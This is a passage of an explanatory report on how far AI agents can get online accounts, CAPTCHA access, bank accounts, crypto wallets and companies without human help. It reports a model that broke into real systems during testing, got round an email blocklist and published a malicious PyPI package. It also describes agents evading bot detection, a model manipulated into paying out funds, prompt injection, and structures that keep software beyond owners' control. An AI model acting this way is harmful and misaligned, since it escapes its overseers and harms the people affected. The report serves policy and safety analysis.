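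It is also unclear how autonomous the agent was. When a reader suggested that a person might be posing as an AI, Schneier replied "Possibly" and added that the email and a second one in the same post read like AI writing. The second sender, also a self-described agent, had read the sign-up forms of 477 Lemmy servers. Of the 257 servers that require a written application, eight included an instruction meant to expose language models. The first sender ran its own mail server, and recipients accepted six of its seven messages. Most mail services rejected the address of the second sender's server, so it had to go through another provider.

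Field Notes Studio's *The Signup Wall*, an undated post by an anonymous company that says it is run entirely by AI agents, gives a similar account. Puzzles stopped the company's agents at the code-hosting sites GitHub and GitLab. Codeberg, another code host, rejected their email address as disposable, and several services required a code sent by text message. The agents now try a barrier a couple of times and then pass it to a person, who clears it in about two minutes and hands over the account. Their access is therefore delegated rather than unaided, but they carry out every later step without the person.

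Anthropic has documented a case in which a model opened an account unaided. In September 2026 it published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, set out to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. It needed a PyPI account, which required an email address. It first tried an email service that required a phone number, and looked for payment credentials and cryptocurrency to buy a phone number. When this failed, it got an address from another service that PyPI had not blocked, opened the account and published three versions of the package, which was installed on fifteen systems.

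In this one case, the model got past the email blocklist but not the phone requirement. A blocklist only stops services that someone has already added to it, while getting a phone number usually costs money. The model was running without the misuse filters and monitoring that accompany Anthropic's public releases, though Anthropic noted in its first report, in July, that the model did have its usual safety training. The incident therefore shows what a capable model can do, but it is weaker evidence of what a customer could get the released version to do.

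### CAPTCHA scores from 2025 to 2026

Both anonymous accounts name CAPTCHAs as a main obstacle. *Open CaptchaWorld* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025), presented at the NeurIPS conference, introduced the first open benchmark of how well agents solve them. It has 225 puzzles of 20 types, modelled on commercial ones, such as sliding a piece into place, clicking icons in a given order, and adding up the scores on a dartboard. An agent sees screenshots of a real browser and has to click, drag and type to submit an answer. Humans solved 93.3% of the puzzles. The best agent, built on OpenAI's o3, solved 40%, and those built on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 25%. Each agent went through the 20 types once, so a single puzzle changes its score by about five points.

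MBZUAI, the university behind the benchmark, says in *CAPTCHAs aren’t just annoying, they’re a reality check for AI agents* (2025) that the project grew out of a shopping agent that kept getting stuck at login and checkout. Agents often understood a puzzle but clicked a few dozen pixels away from the target or could not stop a slider at the right point. Sometimes they relied on an image's file name instead of looking at the image. Most of these are failures of fine control, which developers of browsing agents have strong commercial reasons to fix.

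The 2025 scores were out of date within months. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, reports that GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro solved every puzzle of one earlier type, which involved picking out an animal. In another type, "Bingo", the player swaps two tiles to complete a row. The two models solved 80–90% of these puzzles, up from none for the o3 agent.

They then designed 27 new types, such as counting holes and recognising shapes that are visible only in motion. Humans solved 98.8% of these, in 31 seconds on average, while the best model, GPT-5.2, solved 5.9%. Part of this gap comes from selection, because the researchers kept a type only if Gemini 3 Flash solved under 30% of a pilot set and people solved over 90%. Liu and colleagues also argue that cost would deter attackers, but the cost depends on the model. Running GPT-5.2 cost $3,122, or more than $100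 per solved puzzle, while Gemini 3 Flash attempted the whole set for $6.50 and solved about 3%, at less than 50 cents per solved puzzle. A site using these puzzles would therefore have to rely on limiting repeated attempts, at least until models learn to solve the puzzles, as they did with Bingo.

### Recognising agents by their behaviour

Many websites now check how a visitor moves the mouse, how fast they type and how long they take, as well as whether they solve the puzzle. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) measured how much harder these checks make CAPTCHAs for AI models. It tested eight models on ten types of CAPTCHA, first on plain pages, then on cluttered pages, with harder puzzles, and with a check on whether the clicks and drags looked like a genuine attempt. The table gives success rates for the three strongest models.

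| Model | Plain page | Cluttered page | Harder puzzles | Behaviour checked too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 79% | 62% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 66% | 24% | 45% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70% | 70% | 37% | 26% |

Not every puzzle type had a harder or a behaviour-checked version, so the columns are not exactly comparable. On the eight types that had both versions, Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 88% to 24% when the researchers also checked its behaviour. Even so, a score of 45% is weak protection if a site allows several tries, because three independent attempts would succeed at least once 83% of the time. By October, *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (Song, Peng and colleagues, 2026) had reported that GPT-5.5 passed 67% of a slightly different set of behaviour-checked puzzles with existing agent software and 80% with the researchers' own software. Stronger models would probably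 pass more.

The benchmark runs on a simulated page and leaves out much of the data that commercial bot detectors use, including the browser fingerprint. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) collected such data on a website built for the study. Seven browsing agents, including products from OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity, booked flights, shopped and wrote forum posts, about 1,000 times each, and 56 students did the same tasks. The researchers then trained a classifier to tell the visitors apart. Using only browser fingerprints, it scored 0.82 out of a perfect 1, because several agents run in the same browsers that people use. Using typing, scrolling and mouse movements, it scored over 0.999. People type more slowly and much less evenly than the agents, several of which paste whole passages at once.

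That near-perfect score comes from telling apart seven known agents, most of which their makers had not tried to disguise. Wang and colleagues warn that future agents may behave more like people. Websites may not use such methods, either. The free bot tools from Cloudflare, which protects and hosts websites, blocked only one of the seven. Agents that run on a user's own computer use that person's home internet connection, so their IP address gives a site little reason for suspicion.

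*Detecting Bot Detection* (2026) cites a survey of 100,000 popular websites in which 8% fingerprinted their visitors intensively. The true share is probably higher, because researchers do such surveys with automated browsers, which the sites may block. The paper also cites a study in which automated visits missed up to 45% of the fingerprinting sites that real users encounter.

A more basic problem for bot detection is that many websites now want some agents as customers. In *Enabling a safe agentic web with reCAPTCHA*, Zhen and Hamilton (2025), who work on Google's bot-detection service, give the example of a product launch. Ten thousand shoppers might each send an agent to buy one item, or one scalper might send ten thousand agents to buy everything, and a conventional security system would classify both as the same attack. Google is therefore moving towards checking which agent is visiting,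 whom it is acting for, and what it is doing. For suspicious visits, it has introduced a challenge in which the user must scan a code with a physical phone. This is much harder for software alone than a picture puzzle, but a person who wants to help an agent can scan the code for it.

Schneier's correspondent complained that sites refused it the same way whether or not it declared itself an AI, which gives agents a reason to hide what they are. An agent can get around this problem if a person is willing to vouch for it.

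### How the Cloudflare and Stripe protocol works

With delegated access, a person normally opens the account first. At the end of April 2026, Cloudflare (2026) announced a protocol, designed with Stripe, that lets the agent open the account itself on the person's behalf. The protocol is part of a product called Stripe Projects.

1. A person signs in to Stripe on their computer, starts a project and tells the agent what to build.
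2. The agent searches a catalogue of services in a format that software can read. It might choose web hosting and a domain name.
3. Stripe attests the person's identity to Cloudflare, meaning that it vouches for who the signed-in user is.
4. If nobody has a Cloudflare account under that person's email address, Cloudflare creates one automatically. If an account exists, the person sees a standard permission screen and decides whether to let the agent in.
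5. Cloudflare sends back a credential with which the agent can operate the account.
6. When the agent buys something, Stripe sends Cloudflare a payment token, a code that Cloudflare can charge in place of a card. The agent never sees the card number, and by default it can spend at most $100 a month with any one provider.

By the end, the agent has put a working website online at a domain it just bought, without filling in a sign-up form or solving a CAPTCHA. Stripe says the resources are in accounts the user owns, so legally this is delegated access. Stripe's catalogue also includes databases, hosting for AI models, and other services.

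The person still has to sign in to Stripe, add a payment method if none is on file, and accept Cloudflare's terms of service. InfoQ's *Cloudflare and Stripe Let AI Agents Create Accounts, Buy Domains, and Deploy* adds a fourth human step, deciding whether to accept the agent's code changes. The person acts when there is a legal or financial commitment to make, and the agent does the technical work in between. When InfoQ reported on the protocol in May, the three largest cloud providers, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, had nothing comparable and still expected a person to create the account.

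Early critics worried more about mistakes than misuse. In Cloudflare's demonstration, the user asked for a website at superseal.club, and the agent bought superseal.cc. Patrick Hughes, a developer quoted by InfoQ, describes an agent that keeps retrying a failed request overnight and turns a $5 task into a $400 bill. The default limit of $100 a month per provider would stop that loop at $100 if it involved only one provider. But the catalogue lists several dozen providers, and an agent using 30 of them could spend $3,000 a month without exceeding any single limit.

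If the person signs in, accepts the terms, adds a card and never looks at the project again, the agent can keep opening accounts with other providers, buying domains and running servers as long as the card works and no provider requires a fresh agreement to its terms. This is fronted access, and it looks the same to Stripe as an engineer's project that is running smoothly. The catalogue includes the telephone service Twilio and the email service AgentMail, so one login could also get the agent a phone number and an accepted email address. Lacking these was the simplest obstacle that stopped the unaided agents. The user can raise the $100 limit, and if that requires only the same login, an agent in full control of the Stripe account could raise it too.

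### One strong check in place of many weak ones

Without the protocol, an agent that needs ten services has to get through ten sign-up forms, each with its own puzzle, blocklist or phone code. The protocol lets one platform check the person on behalf of all ten providers, so access now depends on that platform's check rather than on each provider's.

This could make it harder for agents to get access without human help. A payment company has more reason than a web host to find out who its customers are. It can also see a customer's spending across many providers, which no single provider can, and could cut it all off at once. An agent without a person's login gains nothing from the protocol, because it would first have to get past the platform's own checks.

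On the other hand, a failure of the single check affects every provider that relies on it. Someone who steals a signed-in Stripe session might be able to open accounts with dozens of companies, whereas a stolen login to one hosting company gives access only to that customer's servers. Cloudflare also says that any platform with signed-in users can take Stripe's role, and many such platforms know little more about a user than an email address. If providers accepted them all, the identity check would be only as strong as the least careful platform's. Cloudflare asks interested platforms to get in touch, so it could turn some away, but its announcement includes nothing like the conditions that US banks must meet before relying on another institution's identity check.

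A person willing to act as a front for an agent can still sign up, but a platform could notice afterwards that the person's agent has opened accounts with twenty providers in a week. The platform would then need a way to tell a front from a developer trying out many services.

### Small servers and AI chips

How much computing power an agent must rent depends on whether it hosts its own model. If it pays an AI company for each use of a model, as Schneier's correspondent apparently did, it can run on a server that costs a few dollars a month. Only an agent that hosts a large model itself needs specialised AI chips, which are expensive and often scarce.

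Large cloud providers have generally asked customers for more to rent AI chips than the contact details and means of payment that are enough for a small server. A new account often starts with a quota of few or no AI chips, so the customer has to request an increase and may have to explain what it is for. Large orders usually go through a sales team and end in a negotiated contract. Smaller companies rent out single chips by the hour with far fewer formalities.

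Providers use quotas mainly to ration chips and avoid unpaid bills, but a quota request also gives an employee a chance to review an unfamiliar customer before providing anything valuable. An agent can write a plausible business case as well as most applicants, so the review will stop it only if the provider checks the answers. The UK's AI Security Institute has tested models on buying computing power, but there is little public evidence on how carefully providers check.

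## Can agents open bank accounts and hold or spend money?

Until recently, most agents paid with a card or login that a person had lent them. During 2026, several financial firms began to offer accounts meant for agents to operate. The legal customer for each of these accounts is still an identified person or company. The products differ in how much that customer has to do once the account is open, and in who pays when the agent makes a mistake.

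### Opening a business account through Meow

Meow, a San Francisco company, launched its agent accounts in April 2026. Partner banks such as Cross River Bank and Grasshopper Bank hold its customers' money, as Meow is not itself a bank. Crawford (2026) announced in *AI Agents Can Now Open and Run Your Business Bank Account* that users could tell Claude, ChatGPT or another assistant to apply for a business account, fund it, issue cards and pay contractors. The Miami Herald reported in *AI agents can now open bank accounts and move your money* that an agent could do all this and also form the company "from a single typed instruction".

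To apply, the customer must be a company with registration papers, a letter confirming its tax number, and an agreement that sets out who owns it and who may sign for it. *Business Banking Account for an LLC* (Arvanaghi, 2026) describes what happens next. Arvanaghi is Meow's chief executive, so this is the vendor's own description of its process.

1. The agent signs up with a business email address whose inbox it can read. Meow emails a code, and the agent enters it.
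2. The agent takes the company's details from its documents and submits them, along with the names and shares of the owners.
3. The agent sends the owner a link to Plaid, a company that checks identities. The owner enters a social security number, photographs a driving licence and takes a selfie, which takes about five minutes.
4. Plaid reports the result to Meow. The agent can ask Meow whether the check has finished, but it never receives the number, the photograph or the selfie.
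5. Meow issues the agent an API key, a secret code that a program presents in place of a password. By default the key lets the agent read the account and request payments.

The checks cover the company and the people behind it. Meow can use the key to confirm that a request comes from software the customer has authorized, but not which model that software runs on or who is giving it instructions.

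Meow's descriptions of the identity step differ. Crawford listed completing the KYC check among the agent's tasks, but two months later Arvanaghi called it "the one step that requires a human". A first-hand trial supports Arvanaghi. Archetype's *Meow Lets AI Agents Open and Run Bank Accounts* (2026), published by an investment fund, describes a user who typed one prompt and did nothing more until the agent reached the verification documents, which the user had to approve. The single instruction described by the newspaper is therefore enough for the agent to do the paperwork, but opening the account also requires the user's approval.

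This is delegated access if the owner supervises the agent, and fronted access if the owner takes the selfie and then leaves the agent in full control. Owners don't have to live in the United States, so an agent's front could live in almost any country that isn't sanctioned or prohibited. An agent without a consenting owner would need a company and an identity that passes Plaid's check. The US government tests of document checks suggest that some products would accept a forgery, but there seems to be no public trial of an agent attempting this with Meow.

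### Who pays for an agent's mistake

If the agent pays a forged invoice for $20,000, the customer is fully responsible under Meow's *Terms of Service* (2026), as for everything else that happens in the account. Meow caps its liability at $100 or the fees the customer has paid over the past year, whichever is greater, with an exception for some arbitration awards. Since Meow charges nothing for the account or for transfers, the cap may well be $100. According to the terms, US consumer protections for electronic payments may not apply either, because the service is only for businesses.

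The partner bank's contract supports the same conclusion. A version of Cross River Bank's *Business Deposit Account Agreement* that predates Meow's agent product treats any instruction sent with the customer's verified credentials as the customer's own, even if the sender had no authority. It also makes the customer responsible for the security of any outside tools connected to the account.

This clause may not settle every case, because the agreement is subject to the US commercial law that governs business payments. Under that law, a bank can generally hold a customer to a payment the customer did not authorise only if the two had agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure and the bank followed it in good faith. But a customer who gave the agent the key and chose its permissions would have trouble arguing that the agent was an intruder.

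A business that banks with Grasshopper Bank through Meow can let its agent make payments, but the bank is more cautious when it deals with agents directly. Its *Programmatic Data Access Beta Program Agreement* lets a client connect an AI agent that can read balances and transactions but cannot move money. Any future power to move money would need a separate agreement with more security controls. Even with read-only access, the client bears the risk of *prompt injection*, in which somebody hides instructions to the agent in text that it will read, such as a merchant's name or a payment description.

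Ant International, the overseas payments affiliate of the Chinese company Ant Group, has gone furthest in the other direction. In September 2026 it introduced Account for Agent, which PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Getting Their Own Bank Accounts* (2026) describes as a business account that an AI agent can hold. The business is still the customer, so the agent "holds" the account only in the looser sense that engineers use. The account checks the agent's identity and monitors its activity, and the business can step in. Ant promises to cover all losses when a malicious prompt tricks the agent or the agent misreads an instruction.

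If Ant honours that promise, it pays the $20,000 in the example, so it has a strong reason to control what agents can do. The promise's value depends on its exclusions and ceilings. Ant had made a narrower commitment before. According to Forrester, a research firm, Ant's merchant business covers losses from stolen accounts when digital wallets let agents pay with their users' payment tokens.

A company that pays for agents' errors must be able to tell when one has occurred. 中金在线's *Forrester：蚂蚁国际全栈AI产品 支付撬动智能体商业* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Forrester analysis, says that Ant's account combines the agent's identity, authorisation, actions and payment in one verifiable record. The record should help establish which agent acted, who authorised the payment, and whether the payment matched the original intention.

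Intention is the hardest of these to establish. If a user asks for a cheap flight to Rome and the agent buys a non-refundable ticket for a 4 a.m. departure, the record can prove what the user typed and what the agent bought, but not whether the user would have accepted that ticket. *Know your agent* (Gordon, 2026) cites a related concern from the International Monetary Fund that an agent can give different answers to the same prompt, while payment systems depend on predictable rules and clear accountability.

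### Agents that use a customer's existing account

Many consumer agents buy things through an account the user already has instead of opening a new one, so the original identity check on the user still applies.

Ant's Agentic Mobile Protocol lets agents pay from digital wallets such as AlipayHK in Hong Kong and KakaoPay in South Korea, and Ant made its code public in September, according to China Economic Review's *Ant to let AI agents shop via digital wallets* (2026). The ten wallets in the first phase serve 1.5 billion consumer accounts. That figure is how many accounts the protocol could reach and doesn't measure how many people have let an agent spend from one.

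Scalable Capital, a German online bank with over a million customers, gives agents much less freedom. Since August its customers have been able to connect Claude, ChatGPT or Grok to their investment accounts. Hong (2026) reports in *A major German bank just let Claude and ChatGPT trade for customers* that the assistant can analyse a portfolio and prepare a trade, but the customer must approve each trade or savings plan. The assistant cannot make payments or withdraw money.

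A ban on withdrawals stops an agent from sending the customer's savings to a stranger, but the agent can still lose them in the market. Hong also describes a test by Elm Wealth, an investment firm, in which four AI models read old newspaper front pages and placed simulated trades. Claude beat human players in 76% of sessions. But the models took stock positions that averaged 7 to 12 times their capital, so a fall of less than 15% could wipe out everything. Scalable's customers would see such an order before it went through, but they might not recognise the danger.

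### Spending controls and their gaps

An owner who doesn't want to approve everything can set limits instead. Most agent payment products combine several of the following controls.

| Control | What it does | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual card | Gives the agent its own card number, with a limit, that the owner can cancel separately | Sellers can overcharge within the limit |
| Payment token | Replaces the card or account number with a code for a particular seller or use | Somebody who steals the token may be able to use it for that purpose |
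| Limit per payment | Blocks any single payment above a set amount | The agent can make many smaller payments |
| Daily cap | Blocks further payments once the day's total reaches a set amount | Losses can continue the next day |
| Allowlist | Restricts payments to recipients the owner has approved | An approved supplier can send a wrong bill |
| Approval threshold | Holds larger payments until a person agrees | The person may agree without reading |
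| Revocation | Cancels the agent's key or card | Money already sent may be gone |

Meow offers most of these. Owners can turn bank transfers and card spending on or off separately, and set a maximum per payment and per day, according to Crawford. By default, the agent can only request a payment, which the owner must then approve. Owners can remove this step by opting for full autonomy. If a company uses several agents, each can have its own key with different permissions, and the owner can revoke one key without affecting the others.

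Arvanaghi stresses that Meow enforces the limits through the key, outside the model. In November 2024 the organisers of a game called Freysa instead gave a language model control of a pot of cryptocurrency and relied on an instruction never to release the money. They charged players for each message they sent to the model. On the 482nd attempt a player persuaded it to pay out about $47,000. If the software around the model had required a second person to approve payments, the same message would have produced only a payment request.

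Limits set for each agent add up, just as Stripe's limits for each provider do. ClawHub's *Canopy* describes a product in which an organisation fills one wallet and gives each agent its own spending cap, allowlist and approval threshold. If *n* agents each have a daily cap of *D* and nobody notices a problem for *t* days, the most they can lose is

n × D × t

or the balance of the wallet, if that is smaller. Three agents with a cap of $500 a day can lose $10,500 in a week without breaking any rule. Checking the account daily would reduce this to $1,500, which may do more good than a slightly lower cap.

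Crawford says owners can approve a payment wherever they already work, including in Claude, by text message or in the chat app Telegram. This is convenient, but approval works as a control only if the agent cannot give it itself. A front who gives the agent the login used to set the limits removes every control in the table except those that only the bank or payment company can change.

### How a program creates its own wallet

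An agent with no bank account can still hold money in a self-custodied wallet, which any computer can create in a fraction of a second. On networks such as Bitcoin and Ethereum, the program begins by picking a random whole number *k*, the private key, from a range of about 10⁷⁷. It then calculates a public key:

K = k × G

*G* is a fixed point on a curve that everybody on the network uses. Multiplying it by *k* means adding it to itself *k* times under the curve's rules. Calculating *K* from *k* is easy, but there is no publicly known practical way to calculate *k* from *K*. The program then uses a standard formula to shorten *K* into an address that anybody can send coins to.

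To spend the coins, the program uses *k* to digitally sign a message such as "send 5 coins to this address". Other computers on the network check the signature against *K*. If it matches and the sending address has enough coins, they accept the transfer, whether a person or a program signed it.

KYC rules don't apply to the wallet because they cover firms with customers, and a person or program that creates it by generating a random number isn't anyone's customer. Gong notes that software-controlled addresses can already trade without a human-facing account in decentralised finance (financial services that run as programs on a blockchain), but that this doesn't make such markets safer.

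Creating a wallet is poor evidence of an agent's ability, since a short script can do it. A new wallet is also empty, so the agent can't spend anything until somebody sends it coins or it earns or steals them.

Many products sold as agent wallets don't give the agent this much control. Base, a blockchain network that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase started, lets users connect an AI assistant to their wallets. The assistant can prepare a transfer, a currency swap or a signature, but the user must then approve it through a link, which recreates the approval step of a bank account.

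### How x402 payments work

A program buying something for a tenth of a cent can't sensibly pay by card, because the fees would be many times the price. In 2025 Coinbase launched x402, a protocol for such payments, which are normally made in stablecoins. It is named after the web's error code 402, "Payment Required", which early designers of the web reserved but hardly anybody used. An agent would buy a weather forecast from a paid service, for example, as follows.

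1. The agent's software requests the forecast from the seller's server, as a browser would request a page.
2. The server replies with code 402 and a price list that software can read: the amount, the accepted coin, the blockchain and the address to pay.
3. The agent's software compares the price with its limits. If the price is acceptable, the software signs an authorisation to transfer that amount to that address before a deadline.
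4. It repeats the request with the signed authorisation attached.
5. The server checks the signature and the balance, usually through a payment company known as a facilitator, which submits the transfer to the blockchain.
6. The server sends the forecast and a receipt.

All this can take a few seconds. The agent doesn't need an account with the seller, and the seller sees an address instead of a name. In the usual arrangement, the facilitator also pays the blockchain's fee, so the agent needs only one kind of coin. Unlike a card payment, the transfer has no built-in dispute process. If the forecast is nonsense, the buyer has to ask the seller for a refund.

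By early 2026, x402 had handled more than $600 million and had nearly 500,000 active AI wallets, according to figures the Miami Herald took from the cryptocurrency site DailyCoin. Neither figure is strong evidence of independent agent activity, because one program can create thousands of wallets and some of the activity in late 2025 came from people buying speculative tokens.

An agent can mostly use this method to buy things that other programs deliver over the internet, such as data, web searches and answers from AI models. It could also rent computing power through Akash Network, a marketplace where owners rent out spare machines and customers can pay from a wallet.

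The bank and wallet routes also overlap. Meow's payment tool can send both ordinary bank transfers and stablecoins, so an agent with a willing company behind it can receive dollars from a customer and then pay a program on a blockchain.

### Where others regain control over the money

An agent can create a wallet without going through a firm, but it may need one to use the coins. If it wants to convert them to ordinary money, it faces an exchange's identity check. It could ask somebody with a verified account to convert them, but it would then be relying on that person as a front. Blockchains such as Bitcoin and Ethereum also keep a permanent public record of every transfer, so investigators who connect one address to a crime can follow the coins to an exchange and ask it for the account holder's name.

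The largest stablecoin issuers, Circle and Tether, can act earlier by blocking an address so that their coins there can't be moved. In 2022, Circle blocked addresses belonging to Tornado Cash, a service that obscures where coins come from, after the US Treasury sanctioned the service. The GENIUS Act, the US stablecoin law of 2025, requires issuers to be able to freeze coins when lawfully ordered to. Freezing works only if someone identifies the right address while the coins are still there, and a program can move them at any hour.

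Bitcoin and ether, Ethereum's own currency, have no issuer that could freeze them. An agent could keep its savings in either to avoid freezing, at the risk of large price swings. But x402 sellers mostly want stablecoins, so a company can freeze the money that is most useful for payments between programs.

Facilitators are another place to intervene. Coinbase screens the payments that pass through its own facilitator against sanctions lists. This catches known addresses, but an agent can create a new one for every purchase. Sellers can also use a different facilitator or settle payments themselves.

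A cloud provider that accepts payment through x402 can still require a login or a verified company before it rents out a machine. If all important sellers of computing power did so, money would be much less useful to an agent without human help. But a small seller with idle machines has an incentive to skip these checks, and one willing seller may be enough for a single agent.

### Truth Terminal and the legal owner of an agent's coins

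The best-known AI agent linked to a fortune is Truth Terminal, a chatbot that posts on the social network X. Andy Ayrey, an artist and researcher from New Zealand, launched it in 2024. That July the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen exchanged messages with the bot and sent it $50,000 in bitcoin. In October an anonymous person created a cryptocurrency called Goatseus Maximus, or GOAT, inspired by a joke religion in the bot's posts. The bot promoted it, and within weeks GOAT coins were worth a total of over $1 billion. Admirers also sent coins to the bot's publicly known wallet, which came to hold millions of dollars' worth.

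That was a value on paper, because the market for such coins is thin and selling a large holding would have pushed the price down. Press reports still called the bot the first AI millionaire.

Truth Terminal owned none of these assets, because a chatbot is not a legal person. It did not control the coins either, since Ayrey controlled the wallet and also reviewed the bot's posts. Ayrey was therefore the legal holder, and would remain so until transferring the assets to another entity. Ayrey planned for an organisation called the Truth Collective to look after them until the law recognises AI systems as persons. The bot's ability to attract money is significant, but it could not have spent any of that money alone.

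Others have tried to give an agent control that its makers cannot take back at will. In October 2024, developers from the technology groups Flashbots and Nous Research ran a bot inside a secure enclave, a part of a computer chip designed to hide its contents even from the machine's owner. For a fixed period, the developers could not access the bot's passwords or wallet key.

Such an arrangement would not make the agent the owner. Britain's Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 confirms that a digital asset can be property even though it is neither a physical object nor a claim against somebody, but the owner still has to be a person or a company. If the agent earned the coins while working for a principal, the principal has the obvious claim. If it stole them, they generally still belong to the victim. The hardest case is an agent that earned money from willing customers after somebody launched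 and abandoned it. Its developer probably has the best claim to the coins, but may not want to make it because that would invite claims from anyone the agent has harmed.

A court could decide who owns the money and still be unable to hand it over. If the money is in bitcoin and the only copy of the key is inside the enclave, the rightful owner has to wait until the agent sends the money or someone extracts the key.

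## Can an agent form or control a company?

Someone has to own the coins in an abandoned agent's wallet, and that owner could be a company or a person. US states register a company for anyone who files a short form and pays a fee, usually without checking the filer's identity. An AI agent can fill in the form, but some later steps require a human's name.

### The Manfred case

On 1 May 2026 ClawBank, a start-up that builds financial services for AI agents, announced that its agent Manfred had set up a US company. Manfred also had a tax number for the company, a federally insured bank account and a cryptocurrency wallet. According to Claw Times, ClawBank's founder, Justice Conder, told the news site CoinDesk by email that, as far as the company knew, this was the first time an agent had "autonomously initiated and completed the legal formation of its own corporation". Claw Times also reports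 that no human told Manfred what to do next at any step. *Manfred Has an EIN* (2026), published by BlockEden.xyz, which sells blockchain services, called the company's formation "a category-creating event".

The agent's full name, Manfred Macx, comes from the hero of Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando*, who sets up companies run by software. Reports differ on what the agent did. Conder spoke of a corporation, while BlockEden.xyz describes a limited liability company (LLC), which has simpler rules. JBizNews reports that Manfred registered the company in Ohio after mentioning a bank account in a manifesto. If that account was real, it presumably belonged to somebody else, since the company did not yet exist.

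A US company exists because a state has registered it. Its employer identification number (EIN) identifies it to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, though a company can do little without one because banks ask for it. Griffin (2026), in *ClawBank AI Manfred forms its own US corporation and gets bank account*, overstates the EIN's role by describing it as a code that allows Manfred to operate legally as a business.

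The IRS's rules on the responsible party give reason to doubt the word "autonomously". Unless the applicant is a government body, the responsible party must be the individual who ultimately owns or controls the company, or who directs it and its money. The IRS does not accept a nominee, meaning someone with limited authority to act for the company, usually only during its formation. Its online form also requires the responsible party's Social Security number or individual taxpayer number. Foreigners who have neither must apply by phone, fax or post.

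BlockEden.xyz and Claw Times both report that Manfred applied online and had the EIN within seconds. If so, somebody's taxpayer number was on the form, because software cannot have one. It may have been Conder's, but ClawBank doesn't appear to have said publicly whose it was. BlockEden.xyz also says the bank received the customer information US law requires, which for a company account includes the details of at least one person who controls the company.

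Manfred may well have carried out every step in a browser without further instructions, which would be an achievement for an agent. It would still be delegated access if Conder or a colleague agreed to appear on the forms, or fronted access if that person then left the agent to run the company. Nothing published suggests that Manfred did this without a consenting person.

Fronted access also raises a problem with the tax form, which must name the company's responsible party. An owner who could still shut the company down probably counts as that party, even if an agent makes all the daily decisions. If nobody could shut it down, the company might be unable to fill in the form truthfully, because the person named would not control the company and the software that did could not be named.

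### Meow's two descriptions of company formation

Meow made a similar announcement on 28 May. In *AI Agents Can Now Form Your Company*, Arvanaghi (2026) wrote that an agent could form an LLC, a corporation or a partnership in any US state and open the bank account in the same conversation. Arvanaghi also wrote that "each agent can run its own LLC."

Twelve days later, Arvanaghi's *The One-Prompt Business* (2026) described something more modest. It said that fully automated formation of an LLC "doesn't exist yet" and that customers were getting "orchestration assistance". An agent could compare the states, prepare the answers and watch for the email with the tax number, which made up roughly 80% of the thinking. The filing went through a formation service such as Stripe Atlas or Clerky, whose web forms still needed a human. Meow's *Form a business and bank account with your AI agent*, an undated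 product page, invites customers to "start formation", which is consistent with either description.

Arvanaghi also expects the EIN to take one to two weeks, whereas Manfred's arrived in seconds. The application method probably explains the difference. The IRS's online form gives an answer immediately, but a formation service adds its own processing time, and many of its customers are foreigners who cannot use the online form.

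The IRS issues only one EIN per responsible party per day, a limit that would apply even to a fully automated service. A person who wanted a separate company for every agent could therefore form at most 365 a year, and their name would be on all of them.

### Forming an LLC step by step

| Step | What software can do | Where a person comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a state and a name | Everything | Nowhere |
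| Appoint a registered agent, who receives legal papers (no relation to AI agents) | Find and pay a commercial one | The registered agent is a resident of the state or a firm with an address there |
| File the formation document | Fill it in and submit it | Somebody signs it, though the state rarely checks who |
| Adopt an operating agreement, the contract that governs the company internally | Draft it | The owners, known as members, agree to it |
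| Apply for an EIN | Fill in the form | The form names an individual as responsible party |
| Open a bank account | Submit the application and documents | The bank verifies the people who own and control the company |
| Stay registered | File reports and pay taxes on time | The IRS expects to hear within 60 days if the responsible party changes |

The checks get stricter in the later steps of setting up a company. Delaware's formation document for an LLC need not name any owner. It gives the company's name and its registered agent's details, and an "authorised person" signs it. An AI agent acting alone could probably get this document accepted, but would likely have trouble getting a tax number and more trouble opening a bank account.

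If an agent registers an LLC with an invented owner, the register would show a company that may never have existed in law. Under the current uniform LLC act, a model statute on which many states base their own, an LLC comes into being only once at least one person has become a member, and an invented owner is not a person. Anyone who later dealt with the company could raise this in court.

### Software that runs a company a person owns

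Control is much easier to arrange than ownership. The owner of an LLC can do whatever an AI agent recommends, or give it the company's logins. Quinn mentions a shop in San Francisco where an AI agent named Luna chooses the stock, sets prices and hires staff, none of which requires Luna to hold a legally recognised position.

An owner can also write the arrangement into the operating agreement, because LLC law lets members decide most management questions. Corporations are less flexible, and Delaware requires all their directors to be natural persons. UK law requires every company to have at least one director who is a natural person. Some states have gone further for businesses governed through blockchain software. For example, a 2021 Wyoming law allowed an LLC to describe itself as "algorithmically managed".

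In all these arrangements, a member can still change the agreement, dismiss the agent or close the company. The agent therefore keeps control only as long as the owner allows it, unless the owner can be removed from the structure.

### Bayern's company without members

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued that US law may allow an AI agent to form or control a company. He first made the argument in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014) and expanded on it in *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2015).

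1. A person registers an ordinary LLC and becomes its only member. Nobody disputes that this is legal.
2. The member adopts an operating agreement under which the company will act as a particular program decides. Contracts often make duties depend on something outside them, as when the interest on a loan follows a market index. Bayern sees no reason why the outside thing cannot be the output of software.
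3. The agreement provides that the company will continue even if it has no members.
4. The member withdraws. Under the uniform act a member always has the power to do this, even if it breaches the agreement.

The result would be a company that owns property, makes contracts and follows the program's decisions, which no human would be entitled to overrule. The program would control a legal person without becoming one, but for most practical purposes that might be just as good.

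The uniform act dissolves an LLC after 90 consecutive days without members, but Bayern argues that this is only a default rule, which the clause in step 3 overrides. The act lists the matters that an operating agreement cannot change, and the list includes a court's power to order dissolution but not the 90-day rule. Bayern's argument is weaker in states whose statutes are worded differently. Delaware's, for example, dissolves an LLC that has no members unless a new member joins, normally within 90 days.

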